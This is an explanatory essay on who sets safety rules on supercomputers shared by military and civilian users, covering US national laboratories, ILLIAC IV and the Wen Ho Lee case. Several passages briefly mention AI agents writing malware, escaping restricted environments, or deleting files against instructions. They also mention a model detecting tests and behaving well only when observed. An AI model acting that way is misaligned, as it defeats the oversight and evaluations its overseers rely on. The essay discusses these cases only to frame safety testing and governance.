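# Who sets safety rules on computing clusters shared by armed forces and civilian researchers

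## What a shared cluster is and who can make rules for it

A supercomputer is a large number of processors wired together so that they can work on one problem. Governments buy the biggest ones for weapons research, weather forecasting and basic science, and one machine often serves several of these purposes. In recent years, some of these machines have begun to train and run advanced AI models. Weapons designers and university scientists may share such a machine, and it is not obvious who decides what safety rules apply to the AI.

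*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can count as a single system. A shared cluster is a large computer, or a linked group of them, where defence users and civilian researchers share the computing time or the site. Its owner has unusual power over AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner can physically keep people away from chips, while data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the very long list of numbers it consists of, can run the model somewhere else.

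### Ways of sharing a machine

The simplest arrangement gives civilian researchers time on a defence machine. In 2005 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, had two new computers used mainly to check the design and reliability of warheads. They were open to nonclassified research roughly 12% of the time, according to Physics Today's *World's Fastest Supercomputers Open to Academia* (2005).

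Jobs can also run side by side. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) is a civilian centre in Tennessee that belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE). In its *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024), OLCF tells researchers with proprietary or export-controlled code that open projects may be running at the same time and that foreign nationals may be on the system. A project can reserve the whole machine, but OLCF then counts all of the machine's time against the project's allocation.

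A partition, which is a part of a computing site with its own users, network and security rules, separates people more firmly. LLNL offers an open environment, a secure one for classified work, and a further network for "secret national security information". Some sites separate users further by running twin machines. LLNL uses El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025, for classified work, and its *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) describes Tuolumne as the unclassified counterpart for open science.

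Sometimes the owner moves a whole machine from an open network to a classified one, and civilian researchers lose access to it. Livermore's Sequoia moved in 2013 after a period of open science runs, and then worked exclusively for the nuclear stockpile programme (Johnston, 2013). El Capitan followed in 2025. Before its classified operations began, it ran a tsunami early-warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing (LLNL, 2026). Four days before the move, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) warned users in *El Capitan Systems* that the machine's file system would start clean and preserve no data. Venado at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, has also moved, and Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that it now runs OpenAI's models.

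### From application to deletion

Rules take effect at specific stages of a job, and OLCF publishes its policies in enough detail to trace a job through those stages. Suppose a university group wants to test a language model there.

The group's lead scientist applies with a defined project, and all later work on the machine must stay within the approved scope. When the group requests software, OLCF asks whether it is export controlled. Each member must prove their identity and receives a token that generates one-time passwords. The centre refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and bars work on behalf of those countries' nationals. If a project handles controlled data, staff also check the nationality of each person who joins.

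The group then loads its model and data. It may not bring any national security information, or anything on the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It must also comply with the licence of every piece of software it uses, so a model supplier's terms in effect become part of the centre's rules.

The group has no privacy while its job runs, because employees and authorised vendor personnel with administrator rights can reach all data on the system and log in as other users. A group that holds a company's unreleased weights has to trust all of these people, though it chose none of them. Other clauses seem likely to restrict safety testing unintentionally. Users may not introduce malicious software or circumvent access controls, and people who handle sensitive data promise not to test security mechanisms. Yet one ordinary way to test an AI agent is to see whether it will write malware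 or try to break out of the restricted environment it runs in. A council at OLCF reviews special requests every week, but the examples the centre gives are about queue limits and disk space, which are rather different from what a safety tester would have to request.

The lead scientist must submit a progress report every quarter. If a report is a month late, the centre suspends the project's jobs, and if it is three months late, the centre locks out every member. Users doing non-proprietary work also agree to use their best efforts to publish the results openly. When the project ends, the group has 30 days to retrieve its files. The centre currently deletes what remains on a 90-day schedule, but sensitive projects must clear everything within 30 days. OLCF says secure deletion from its tape archive is impossible, so it keeps the tapes in locked cabinets, demagnetises any that it removes,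 and tells users not to keep sensitive data there for long.

Access to a classified partition is much more restricted. LLNL accepts requests for its secure facility only from people who hold a Q clearance, which DOE grants for access to nuclear weapons information. A new user sets up the first password in person at Livermore or receives it by US mail.

### Who makes the rules

The legislature sets the limits within which everyone else makes rules. In the United States, Congress has done this through statutes on federal information security, atomic energy and export control. Congress also created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains US nuclear weapons, and gave its head the power to set separate policies.

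The owner, meaning the body that holds the machine, turns those statutes into orders. The Department of Energy (2024) did this for computer security in an order that covers both its science and weapons laboratories. The order delegates decisions to what DOE calls the lowest appropriate level, which for any given computer is usually one person, the authorising official.

An authorising official is a senior federal officer who formally takes responsibility for running a computer system and accepts whatever security risk remains. Under DOE's order, this officer can authorise a system outright or with conditions, can waive particular controls, and decides whether a change to the system is significant enough to need a fresh authorisation. That last power is important when a laboratory wants to put a large AI model on a machine that is already authorised. The order frames risk mainly as unauthorised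 access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction of information. This would cover an AI agent that deletes files against instructions, but it is less clear that it would cover a model that gives an authorised user subtly wrong answers.

The operator runs the machine day to day, often under contract, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge for DOE. Operators write the user agreement, monitor traffic and suspend accounts, so theirs are the rules researchers deal with directly. Those rules can matter more than who the customer is. For example, Oak Ridge's computing centre, NCCS, also supports HPC11, a machine that serves Air Force Weather, and applies almost the same written rules there as it does to civilian scientists, including the ban on classified information.

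The supplier provides the hardware or the AI model and makes rules through licence terms. A model company can forbid certain uses or refuse to hand over the weights. It can switch the model off if it serves it from its own computers, but if it has installed a copy on a government network, it may have only the contract to rely on.

### When the rule-makers disagree

Within the government, NNSA's policies stand unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. Changes to Department of Energy (DOE) orders take longer to reach contractors, because an order binds a contractor through its contract. When DOE replaces an order, the old requirements stay in force for a contractor until its contract is amended. Two laboratories with the same owner can therefore be working under different versions of a rule.

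Suppliers fall outside this ranking, and whether their rules apply depends on bargaining. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause for buying AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the clause would have taken precedence over a seller's commercial licence terms. Lawyers at Baker Botts wrote that it would give the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding the seller's safety policies. By June GSA had dropped the broad licence from its redraft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the redraft also requires the government to give the seller written notice and a chance to fix the problem before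 ending a contract for cause.

Either side can also end the deal. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that shortly before the March draft, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, an AI company that had fallen out with the Pentagon over a similar phrase, "all lawful purposes". GSA's clause covers sales through its own purchasing schedule, so it would not automatically govern a model that a weapons laboratory obtains another way. But it does show how far a government buyer was prepared to go, and that suppliers could resist.

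### Four questions to ask of any shared cluster

These machines have four kinds of safety rules, and different people are usually responsible for each.

Access rules determine who may have an account and on which partition, while weight-security rules determine how the operator stops people from copying a model. Weight-security rules vary. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a civilian DOE laboratory in Colorado, states in its *Appropriate Use Policy* that it protects its research computers to the "low" federal security baseline and provides no explicit encryption for stored data. That protection is reasonable for climate simulations but weak for a valuable AI model. Weight security also depends on administrators. Idaho National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing* page says that the lab's system administrators can all read user directories and are all US citizens.

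Permitted-use rules settle what people may do with the machine and the models on it. The last kind of rule covers who may test a model for dangerous or unintended behaviour and whether they may disclose what they find. Civilian researchers publish by default. Davies and Vipra (2024), in *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and found that the conditions governments most often attach to publicly funded computing are open publication and particular licences. They also list safety requirements as a possible but less common condition.

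The questions are who decides who gets access, who protects the models, who may test them and publish the results, and who can stop a use. An authorising official has a large say in access and protection, and can stop a use by withdrawing permission for the whole system. The job does not include getting test results published.

### Classification, export control and open research

Classification legally restricts information to people who have a clearance and a need to know. Most US classified information is labelled confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. Nuclear weapons information has its own rules under the Atomic Energy Act. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets of a given kind. A person has a need to know only if someone who controls the information agrees that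 they require it for an official task. A safety researcher with the highest clearance can still be refused at this step, and the person who decides may belong to the organisation whose AI system the researcher wants to examine.

Export controls depend on nationality and destination. They cover listed goods, software and technical data, most of them unclassified, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. This affects AI safety research because many AI safety researchers work outside their country of birth. The laboratories do not exclude all foreigners. NLR generally lets foreign nationals use its machine, from the United States or abroad, but requires written approval before anyone puts export-controlled material on it.

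A Reagan-era policy runs counter to both kinds of restriction. Physics Today reported that the government had used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences where foreigners were present, and that scientific societies protested. The White House responded with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Under the policy, the products of that research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires controls on federally funded fundamental research, the agency has to use classification, and it should decide whether to do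 so before it awards the money.

The directive has a gap, which Physics Today and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists both noted at the time. Agencies must also review research periodically for possible classification, so a project that began in the open can later be classified. The directive also makes an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes". COGR, an association of research universities, nonetheless read the directive in *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) as taking its members' fundamental research out of export control altogether. That is a generous reading, since export controls rest on statutes. In practice, the universities rely on exemptions for fundamental research in the export regulations themselves. The Pentagon has at least told its military departments that it stands by the policy, in a memo reproduced in AAU's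 *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

A university study of how a publicly available AI model behaves clearly fits NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research. A study of the same model as configured by a weapons laboratory may not, because the definition excludes "product utilization" as well as industrial development and design. NSDD-189 also only limits what the government may do to research already under way, and does not entitle anyone to an account on a machine or a model to test.

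### What an alignment evaluator needs

Capability evaluation and alignment evaluation of AI systems are easy to confuse. Capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as helping with a cyberattack or a weapon. The tester pushes the system as hard as possible and scores the result. Alignment evaluation tests whether the system, when it has a choice, pursues the goals its developers intend, including when it believes that nobody is observing it. A model may detect a test and behave well during it, so an alignment evaluator wants to examine the model's internals and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use.

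| The evaluator needs | In order to | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, or deep access to the model | Study its internal activity, or retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour | None in itself if outsiders can get the same model elsewhere; closes off a version trained on secret data |
| Logs of real use | Compare behaviour at work with behaviour in tests | Closes them off, because they contain users' secret questions and files |
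| Computing power | Run the model through thousands of varied situations | Closes off the classified partition; the open one remains |
| Freedom to publish | Let others check the finding and act on it | Removes it, or makes it depend on official review |

Classification hinders the two kinds of testing to different degrees. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, somebody has to write the questions and mark the answers, and both may be secret. If they are, a classified partition is the right place for the work, and perhaps the only one. Alignment tests mostly use invented situations with nothing secret in them, such as an office with some emails and an opportunity to cheat, but the real setting in which the model operates is secret.

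An outside researcher can therefore test the commercial version of a model on an open machine. The results reveal quite a lot about the classified copy if the weights are identical and the work is similar. They reveal much less if the laboratory has trained the model further, connected it to new tools or removed the supplier's filters, and an outsider will often have no way to find out which of these it has done. A researcher with a clearance could find out, but would then need official permission to publish. Giving up the freedom to publish in exchange for access is awkward for independent safety research, which depends on testers who answer to neither the developer nor the user and who can publish what they find.

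### Two expectations of defence owners

People who think defence ownership helps can point to security, money and expertise. Weapons laboratories have decades of experience keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services, which are also among the most dangerous thieves of model weights. The laboratories can afford machines that few civilian bodies could buy. LLNL puts the sustained speed of one, El Capitan, at 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 billion billion calculations a second. They employ people who can tell a useful answer about a weapon from a plausible wrong one. If this view is right, models on defence-owned clusters should be harder to steal and should face tests that no university could run.

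The opposite view is that defence ownership brings secrecy and a conflict of interest. The officer who accepts the risk of a system answers to the head of an organisation that wants to use it. NIST's *authorizing official* glossary entry lists the organisation's mission and its "image, or reputation" among the things this officer must weigh. If a test showed that a valuable model misbehaves, the people able to act on the result would lose a tool they rely on by doing so, and those who might press them to act would lack the clearance to read it. On this view, capability tests will be common on defence-owned machines because the owner already wants to know what its models can do, but alignment tests will be rare or unpublished.

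Both views could be right about the same machine, because a laboratory might guard a model's weights very well but never let an outsider report how the model behaves.

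## ILLIAC IV and the US military's university computing centres

In January 1970 students at the University of Illinois learned that ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer intended for their campus, would spend about two-thirds of its time on work for the US Department of Defense, which was paying for it. Many students and some staff objected, and the machine went to a NASA research centre in California instead. The dispute was about who gets time on the machine, what they may do with it, and whether they may publish, and shared AI clusters now raise the same questions. The Pentagon kept paying universities to run computers, and civilian researchers in Alaska later found out how much their centre depended on that money.

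### A campus machine with a military sponsor

ILLIAC IV was the idea of Daniel Slotnick, a computer designer who came to Illinois in the mid-1960s from the engineering company Westinghouse, where a similar project had lost its military funding. Most computers of the time worked through a calculation one step at a time. Slotnick wanted many processors to carry out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was interested. According to Eric Gilliam, who writes histories of research organisations and draws on Slotnick's memoir, ARPA proposed a small study, but Slotnick refused. He asked for $2 million at the outset and $10 million in total, as proof that the agency was serious, and ARPA agreed.

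The money passed through an Air Force research centre. The university was the prime contractor, and its trustees signed the contract in February 1966, when the estimated cost was just over $8 million (Hord, 1982, *The ILLIAC IV*). *A Description of the ILLIAC IV* (1967), a confidential IBM memo, describes Slotnick's group as responsible for the machine's inception, negotiation and development, with the Burroughs Corporation and Texas Instruments supplying the hardware. So although the military paid, academics largely managed the project, and the university put up a building on campus for the machine.

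According to Gilliam, ARPA and the armed services wanted the computer for anti-submarine warfare, ballistic missile defence and climate dynamics, among other things. ARPA's own computing office was interested in codebreaking, fluid flow, seismic data analysis and economics. In several of these subjects, the same calculation can serve both civilian and military purposes, so a rule that allowed only the civilian work would have been hard to write.

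By January 1970 the cost had passed $24 million, and the designers had cut the machine from 256 processors to 64. Slotnick thought the only way to justify such a sum was to let as many people as possible use the computer. Gilliam reports that this was a major reason the project increasingly emphasized connecting it to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

### What students and staff objected to

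The student newspaper, The Daily Illini, broke the story on January 6, 1970, under the headline "Department of Defense to employ UI computer for nuclear weaponry". *Flash Point* (Metz, 2020) takes the division of computer time from that article, with approximately two-thirds for the Pentagon and one-third for university research. Metz took part in the protests, but the University of Illinois Archives also give the Pentagon's share as two-thirds. This division was only planned, since ILLIAC IV never ran a job at Illinois.

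It is less clear how much of the Pentagon's share would have gone to nuclear weapons work. The newspaper wrote that the machine would play "a vital role" in developing more sophisticated nuclear weapons. Gilliam mentions calculating the effects of nuclear weapons as one of many problems that attracted the Pentagon to this kind of computer. The headline was probably right that nuclear work would run on the machine, but misleading about how much.

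A group called Faculty for University Reform demanded that the university cancel the project immediately. A day later the Radical Union, a student group, made the same demand and also called for an end to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains military officers on campus. The chancellor, Jack Peltason, held a teach-in about the computer.

That spring was violent, and ILLIAC IV was only one cause of the unrest. In late February someone firebombed the ROTC lounge. In early March students rioted for three days when General Electric came to recruit. The University of Illinois Archives place that protest "in wake of" the ILLIAC IV controversy, whereas Metz attributes it to the company's role as a contractor in the Vietnam War. At the end of April a local policeman shot and killed Edgar Hoults, a young Black man who worked at the campus bookshop, and President Nixon announced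 that US troops were going into Cambodia. On May 4 National Guardsmen killed four people at Kent State University in Ohio. Students went on strike from May 6 to 8. On the eve of the strike a mass meeting voted almost unanimously for a resolution to cancel ILLIAC IV, but one striker, Virginia Tenzer-Ballard, wrote to the student newspaper that bringing in the computer, ROTC and recruitment could drive away people who had joined over Cambodia and Kent State.

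During the strike, a newly reorganised group of the computer's opponents, called "The People", stopped opposing its presence on campus and instead tried to prevent the Pentagon from using it for specific military purposes. In effect, this more precise demand was for a permitted-use rule, with someone other than the sponsor having a say in it. Thousands came to the group's "Illiaction" rally on May 9. The march that followed never reached the building site, because protesters blocked a crossroads on the way and the police cleared it.

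Slotnick, who had come to oppose classified research on the machine, announced instead that all its results would be public as long as it stood on university ground. This would have let anyone see what the military was computing, but it met only part of the objection, because an unclassified study of missile defence would still have gone ahead.

### The move to NASA

The project was also spending about $1 million a month from within an academic department, which irritated faculty who had no part in it, and the university turned it into a separate centre. In January 1971 ARPA decided to send the machine to NASA's Ames Research Center, south of San Francisco. Burroughs delivered it in the spring of 1972. Some accounts date the move to 1971, apparently because that was the year of the decision.

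Histories usually attribute the move to the protests. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois* does, and the Computer History Museum's *Parallel Processing* describes the machine going to the Navy's Moffett Field, where Ames is, to avoid turmoil on campuses. Slotnick did fear an attack on the machine, and he had some reason to, as antiwar activists bombed a University of Wisconsin–Madison building that housed an Army mathematics centre in August 1970.

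Lawrence Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office, gave another reason. In a 1976 article reprinted in Hord's book, he recalled that the main question was who could manage a large operational machine. University people, he said, were "unwilling to look at some kinds of problems", perhaps classified or perhaps just sensitive ones. The two explanations are compatible, but Roberts's is more informative about who makes the rules. Guards could have protected a building in Illinois, but they could not have made the university accept classified jobs, and Slotnick had just promised publicly that it would not.

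ARPA and NASA Ames set up the Institute for Advanced Computation in 1971 to develop and run the machine under an agreement between them. From then on, the access rules came from government. According to Hord's book, a user logged in over the ARPANET, sent in a program and data, and waited in a queue. The machine had almost no operating system, so each user had all 64 processors until the job was done. Only operators and maintenance staff entered the machine room at Ames, and most of the institute's staff worked in offices in nearby Sunnyvale. The institute also developed a special high-speed link through which a remote site could use the machine interactively and process classified data on it, the kind of work that Slotnick had ruled out in Illinois.

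ILLIAC IV became operational in November 1975, and its first major job, completed in September 1976, supported a real-time experiment for the Department of Defense. The institute then opened it to other government agencies. In 1976 NASA's aerodynamics researchers used about 20% of the operating time. The other 80% went to what the article in Hord's book calls a "diverse, and often anonymous, group of users". The defence share can't be calculated from these figures, whereas a figure for Illinois had at least been published and could be debated.

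The protesters got the machine off their campus but did not stop its military use. Gilliam reports that in the late 1970s it worked on many of the military applications ARPA had intended, including codebreaking research and an Army problem involving multiple targets. The university lost the third of the computer's time that it was due to receive. The change of sponsor affected the machine's use more than the protests had. The agreement with ARPA expired in 1979 and NASA took sole responsibility, and by the time Hord's book appeared the main application was simulating wind tunnels for aircraft design.

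### The Modernization Program and the Alaska centre

The Pentagon's lasting arrangement for scientific computing is the High Performance Computing Modernization Program, which provides supercomputers to the military's scientists and engineers. An account on the programme's own machines requires a Defense Department sponsor and a background check, so an outside academic normally gets in by working on a defence project. For some years the programme also paid for computing at universities, including at the Arctic Region Supercomputing Center at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, which served the university's own researchers as well.

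Defense Industry Daily's *Up to $100M to U Alaska for Supercomputing Resources* describes a contract under which the programme would reimburse the university's costs, starting with a base award of $14.9 million. Options for four further years could bring the total to $100 million. Under such a contract, the government decides each year whether to take up the next option, so the university has to hire staff and plan its research without knowing whether the contract will be extended.

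In late 2010, Bross (2010) reported for a Fairbanks radio station that the Pentagon was indicating it would not renew a research support contract that covered 80% of the centre's $12 million operating budget. University officials expected to lose half of the 50 staff. The civilian users stood to lose much of their computing centre because of a military spending decision in which they had no part, though nobody had accused them of breaking a rule.

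Senator Mark Begich of Alaska inserted a provision into a defence spending bill that would have barred the Pentagon from spending money to close any of the six computing facilities it contracted with. The provision depended on both houses of Congress passing the bill unchanged, and university officials had little hope of that. But Congress funds the Pentagon and can overrule it, so a university with no power over the programme may have some influence in Congress.

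The centre's chief scientist, Greg Newby, told Bross that it had already prepared to move on. Part of the alternative was civilian money. A National Science Foundation (NSF) project installed two supercomputers and a data storage system for science and engineering researchers across the University of Alaska, and the centre's staff ran them, according to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The UAF Geophysical Institute's *UAF's high performance computing resources just got lot smarter* describes an upgrade to Chinook, a later computer at the university, that added 48 graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work. Another NSF grant, which a computer science lecturer at the university had applied for, provided almost $1 million for the upgrade.

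Civilian users in Alaska thus kept their own machine, on terms closer to ordinary academic ones. But a $1 million equipment grant is very different from $9.6 million a year for operations, so independence from the military probably left them with a good deal less capacity.

Smaller deals of this sort continue. In July 2025 the University of North Dakota (2025) announced a new computing cluster, supported by a research contract from the Army Corps of Engineers' research centre. The cluster uses AI to analyse satellite and other data about the Arctic, and a professor of communication leads the project. The university gets the cluster as part of research that the Army wants and is paying for.

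### How far the funder controls the rules

In these cases, the funder came closest to making the rules on how computing time was divided. The Pentagon's money came with two-thirds of the hours at Illinois, and in Alaska its decision on one contract could determine how much of a centre there was to share. But a funder's share of the hours need not match its share of the budget, and a university can negotiate the hours separately if it does so before the machine arrives.

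Control of research topics was more divided. ARPA had supported a broad range of subjects on ILLIAC IV, but Congress narrowed its freedom with a military procurement act, signed by President Nixon in November 1969, that put Pentagon agencies under pressure to show the military value of the research they funded. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said the department would support only work with a "direct, apparent, and clearly documented relationship" to military functions. The timing was bad for Illinois, because ARPA had to stress the computer's military uses in the same months that the university needed to play them down.

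Military funders also tried to influence hiring and teaching at universities. The University of Illinois Library's *The U of I and the Defense Department* recounts that during the Cold War the Pentagon pressed universities to purge scientists who had been involved with radical groups, and refused security clearances to left-leaning scientists. The military also demanded the right to scrutinise the curricula of about 200 universities that did classified work under its contracts.

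Slotnick's salary and machine both depended on a military contract, but he could still announce that all results would be public because the university was going to operate the computer. ARPA seems to have had no way to overrule him on campus, short of classifying the work and finding someone willing to do it there. It could move the machine, however, and it did. Slotnick's promise covered only what ILLIAC IV did at the university, so it lapsed before the computer had produced any results. NSDD-189, the directive that favours open publication of federally funded research, came 14 years later. It would not have helped, because it protects research results but does not stop a sponsor from moving its computer. A university that wants to guarantee publication of safety tests on a military-funded cluster would need that guarantee in the contract, in terms that still apply if the machine moves.

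## Open and classified computers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The Pentagon paid for ILLIAC IV, but the Department of Energy, a civilian department, owns the supercomputers that simulate US nuclear weapons. It also owns the laboratories that design the weapons. Contractors run the laboratories, and the armed forces receive the finished weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each have some machines for secret work and others for open research. Both laboratories have detailed rules for keeping the two kinds of machine apart, but those at Los Alamos failed badly in the 1990s.

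### A civilian owner with a military customer

During the Second World War the US Army ran the atomic bomb project, and the University of California operated Los Alamos for it under contract. After the war the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run a new agency in control of the laboratories, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over both the laboratories and the weapons. The president could direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. DOE inherited this work in 1977, and its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, now handles it.

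The US nuclear weapons laboratories are "government-owned, contractor-operated", meaning that the government owns the site and the machines, while a contractor employs the scientists and runs the computers. *HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020) names Triad National Security as the operator of Los Alamos. *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011), published nine years earlier, names a different company. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can therefore replace the organisation that writes a machine's user agreement without changing the machine.

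"Defence ownership" of these computers means ownership by a civilian agency with a military mission. A Pentagon order on AI does not automatically apply to a computer at Los Alamos, because DOE and NNSA set the rules there. This is a check on the armed forces, but it does little about the conflict of interest, since NNSA both owns the computers and runs the weapons programme that needs them. Civilian control did not bring openness either, because the 1946 act also created "restricted data", a legal category for information about nuclear weapons that stays secret until the government releases it, no matter who produced it.

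The weapons programme's money also shapes who gets computing time. In 2011, Mohd-Yusof explains, NNSA's simulation programme paid for machines to meet the weapons programme's needs and authorised access on that basis, for users at the three NNSA laboratories. A separate Los Alamos fund paid for unclassified computing. Any scientist at the laboratory could compete for that time through peer-reviewed proposals, and outside collaborators could join in. The laboratory then had about 2.5 petaflops for classified work and 0.31 for unclassified work, a ratio of eight to one. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.)

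Even open work is checked before publication. Mohd-Yusof's slides for a geosciences workshop, an overview of Los Alamos's computers, carry a stamp approving them for public release, even though the laboratory attaches a statement to its papers that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish".

### Three grades of network

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Los Alamos both sort their computers by how sensitive the data may be. The table combines the rules Livermore publishes for its zones with Mohd-Yusof's description of the colour-coded networks at Los Alamos in 2011.

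| | Open to collaborators | Restricted but unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | Collaboration zone: most of the unclassified machines; allows export-controlled files | Restricted zone: a few smaller machines; also allows sensitive unclassified nuclear information | Secure Computing Facility: physically isolated; allows nuclear weapons data up to the level of secret |
| Los Alamos, 2011 | Turquoise: users log in over the internet through a gateway; bars export-controlled code and data | Yellow: the default for unclassified machines, behind a firewall; foreign nationals need special approval | Red: no physical connection to any other network |

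The laboratories differ on export-controlled material. Livermore allows it in the collaboration zone, which admits the most foreigners, and where file permissions presumably keep it from unauthorized users. Los Alamos kept it off the turquoise network, its equivalent of that zone. A university group with export-controlled code could therefore have worked in the shared zone at Livermore but not in the one at Los Alamos.

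Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory split its unclassified computers to bring in more outside partners, including citizens of countries that DOE calls sensitive. In a bulletin from the early 2010s, the lab told users that it would take its open machines off the internal network that staff used for everyday work. Outsiders would no longer need a virtual private network to reach most of them, and citizens of those countries could have accounts.

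In exchange, the laboratory limited access from those machines to staff desktops. It also moved work with more sensitive files to the restricted zone, which required special approval and a second proof of identity. Users can log in from a restricted machine to a collaboration machine but not the other way round, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*.

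### Who gets an account

An outside researcher who wants to use Tuolumne, Livermore's largest open machine, needs a host at the laboratory. The researcher takes an online course, and the host submits the account request. For a foreign national, Livermore also requires the host to arrange a visitor form through its security organisation. DOE sets the policy on foreign access for all its laboratories. Berkeley Lab, a civilian DOE laboratory, reports that the department moved certain approvals to an earlier stage in late 2025.

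On the classified side, a Q clearance only entitles someone to request an account. The user also needs authorisation for a particular part of the classified network, which the laboratory manages year by year. In the open zones, having a host is the more important requirement. Even a safety researcher who is a US citizen with an excellent proposal will not get access unless somebody at the laboratory wants to work with them.

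Some universities have easier access through NNSA's Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program (PSAAP), which funds university centres to do unclassified simulation research using methods that also interest the weapons programme. Researchers at these centres submit a request form directly, like staff from Los Alamos and from Sandia, the third weapons laboratory. LLNL lists nine partners: Colorado, Texas at Austin, Buffalo, MIT, Maryland, New Mexico, Illinois, Stanford and Oregon State. An apparently earlier list from Sandia has six, and only Stanford and Illinois appear on both. Universities therefore seem to lose this easier access when they leave the programme.

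The University of Illinois, where students opposed the ILLIAC IV computer, now takes part in a weapons programme's alliance. In 1970, ILLIAC IV's sponsor wanted to run its own jobs on a campus machine. Alliance researchers instead do unclassified work on the weapons programme's machines, so the university does not have to house a military computer or accept secret jobs on it. NNSA could fund a centre to test AI models in the same way, but it would choose the subject and could stop paying at the end of a funding round.

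### Moving files in and out

Bringing a model into the classified facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is far easier than getting results out. The laboratory's guide to transferring files describes an electronic link that carries data only inwards. Anyone with accounts on both sides can get permission to use it, and the permission does not expire. Files typically arrive within 15 minutes, and the link can take up to a terabyte, enough for the weights of many large models.

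Most users are not allowed to send anything out. Those who need to send files must specify which kinds and get approval from the head of their division or department, and they must renew the account every year. To send a file, the user submits it and alerts a derivative classifier, an employee authorized to judge from official guidance whether material is classified. The classifier moves the file to an area the user cannot access and reads it.

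Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's instructions for reviewers require a second classifier to confirm the decision. The laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Derivative Classifier (DC) Pool Change* (2022) requires classifiers to hold a Q clearance and bars them from reviewing their own files. If they reject a file, they delete it and overwrite the space it occupied. If they pass it, staff copy it to tape and carry the tape by hand to the open side.

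The normal procedure is only for text. Images and films have a separate process, and reviewers should reject any other binary file. Model weights are binary, so a model that the laboratory had trained on secret data could not leave this way. The procedure therefore protects weights quite well, though the laboratory wrote it for documents.

The review process suits safety testing less well. An alignment evaluation can produce thousands of conversations between testers and a model, and two people would have to read everything before it left the classified system. The reviewers judge only whether the text is classified, so they have no formal reason to withhold an embarrassing result. But they belong to the same organisation as the person submitting it, and the department head can decline to renew that person's account.

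A large set of results may also become classified even if each result is unclassified on its own. Los Alamos National Laboratory's guide to classification covers this principle, known as compilation. The guide also covers challenges to a classification, so a tester at the laboratory would have some way to contest the decision.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

Los Alamos had a much weaker barrier between its open and classified computers in the early 1990s. Wen Ho Lee, a mechanical engineer, had worked there since 1978 and belonged to X Division, which designs nuclear weapons. In September 2000, FBI director Louis Freeh explained to two Senate committees how weapons codes had ended up on an open system, in testimony published in the U.S. Senate's *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001).

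The laboratory had an open partition that required no clearance and a secure one for people with Q clearances. A single file system spanned both. Scientists often took unclassified work to the secure side, which had more computing power, and brought it back when they finished. The laboratory provided a machine for this purpose. To bring a file back, the user marked it as unclassified, and the system relied on that mark.

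Freeh testified that in 1993 and 1994 Lee spent nearly 40 hours over 70 days moving 19 collections of classified files to the open partition. The files were equivalent to about 400,000 pages and included programs for simulating nuclear weapons, the exact dimensions of warheads and the results of nuclear tests. Lee then copied them to portable tapes on a colleague's computer in another division. By 1997 the laboratory was letting staff attach tape drives directly to secure computers, and Lee made another tape without using the open partition.

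The files stayed on the open system for up to six years. The system had recorded each transfer, but apparently nobody acted on the records. The files were discovered in March 1999, when the FBI searched Lee's office while investigating how China had obtained information about the W-88, a US warhead.

In December 1999 the Justice Department indicted Lee on 59 counts. Thirty-nine fell under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. Lee spent 278 days in jail, at first in solitary confinement for all but one hour a week. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, unlawfully keeping national defence information, and the government dropped the rest.

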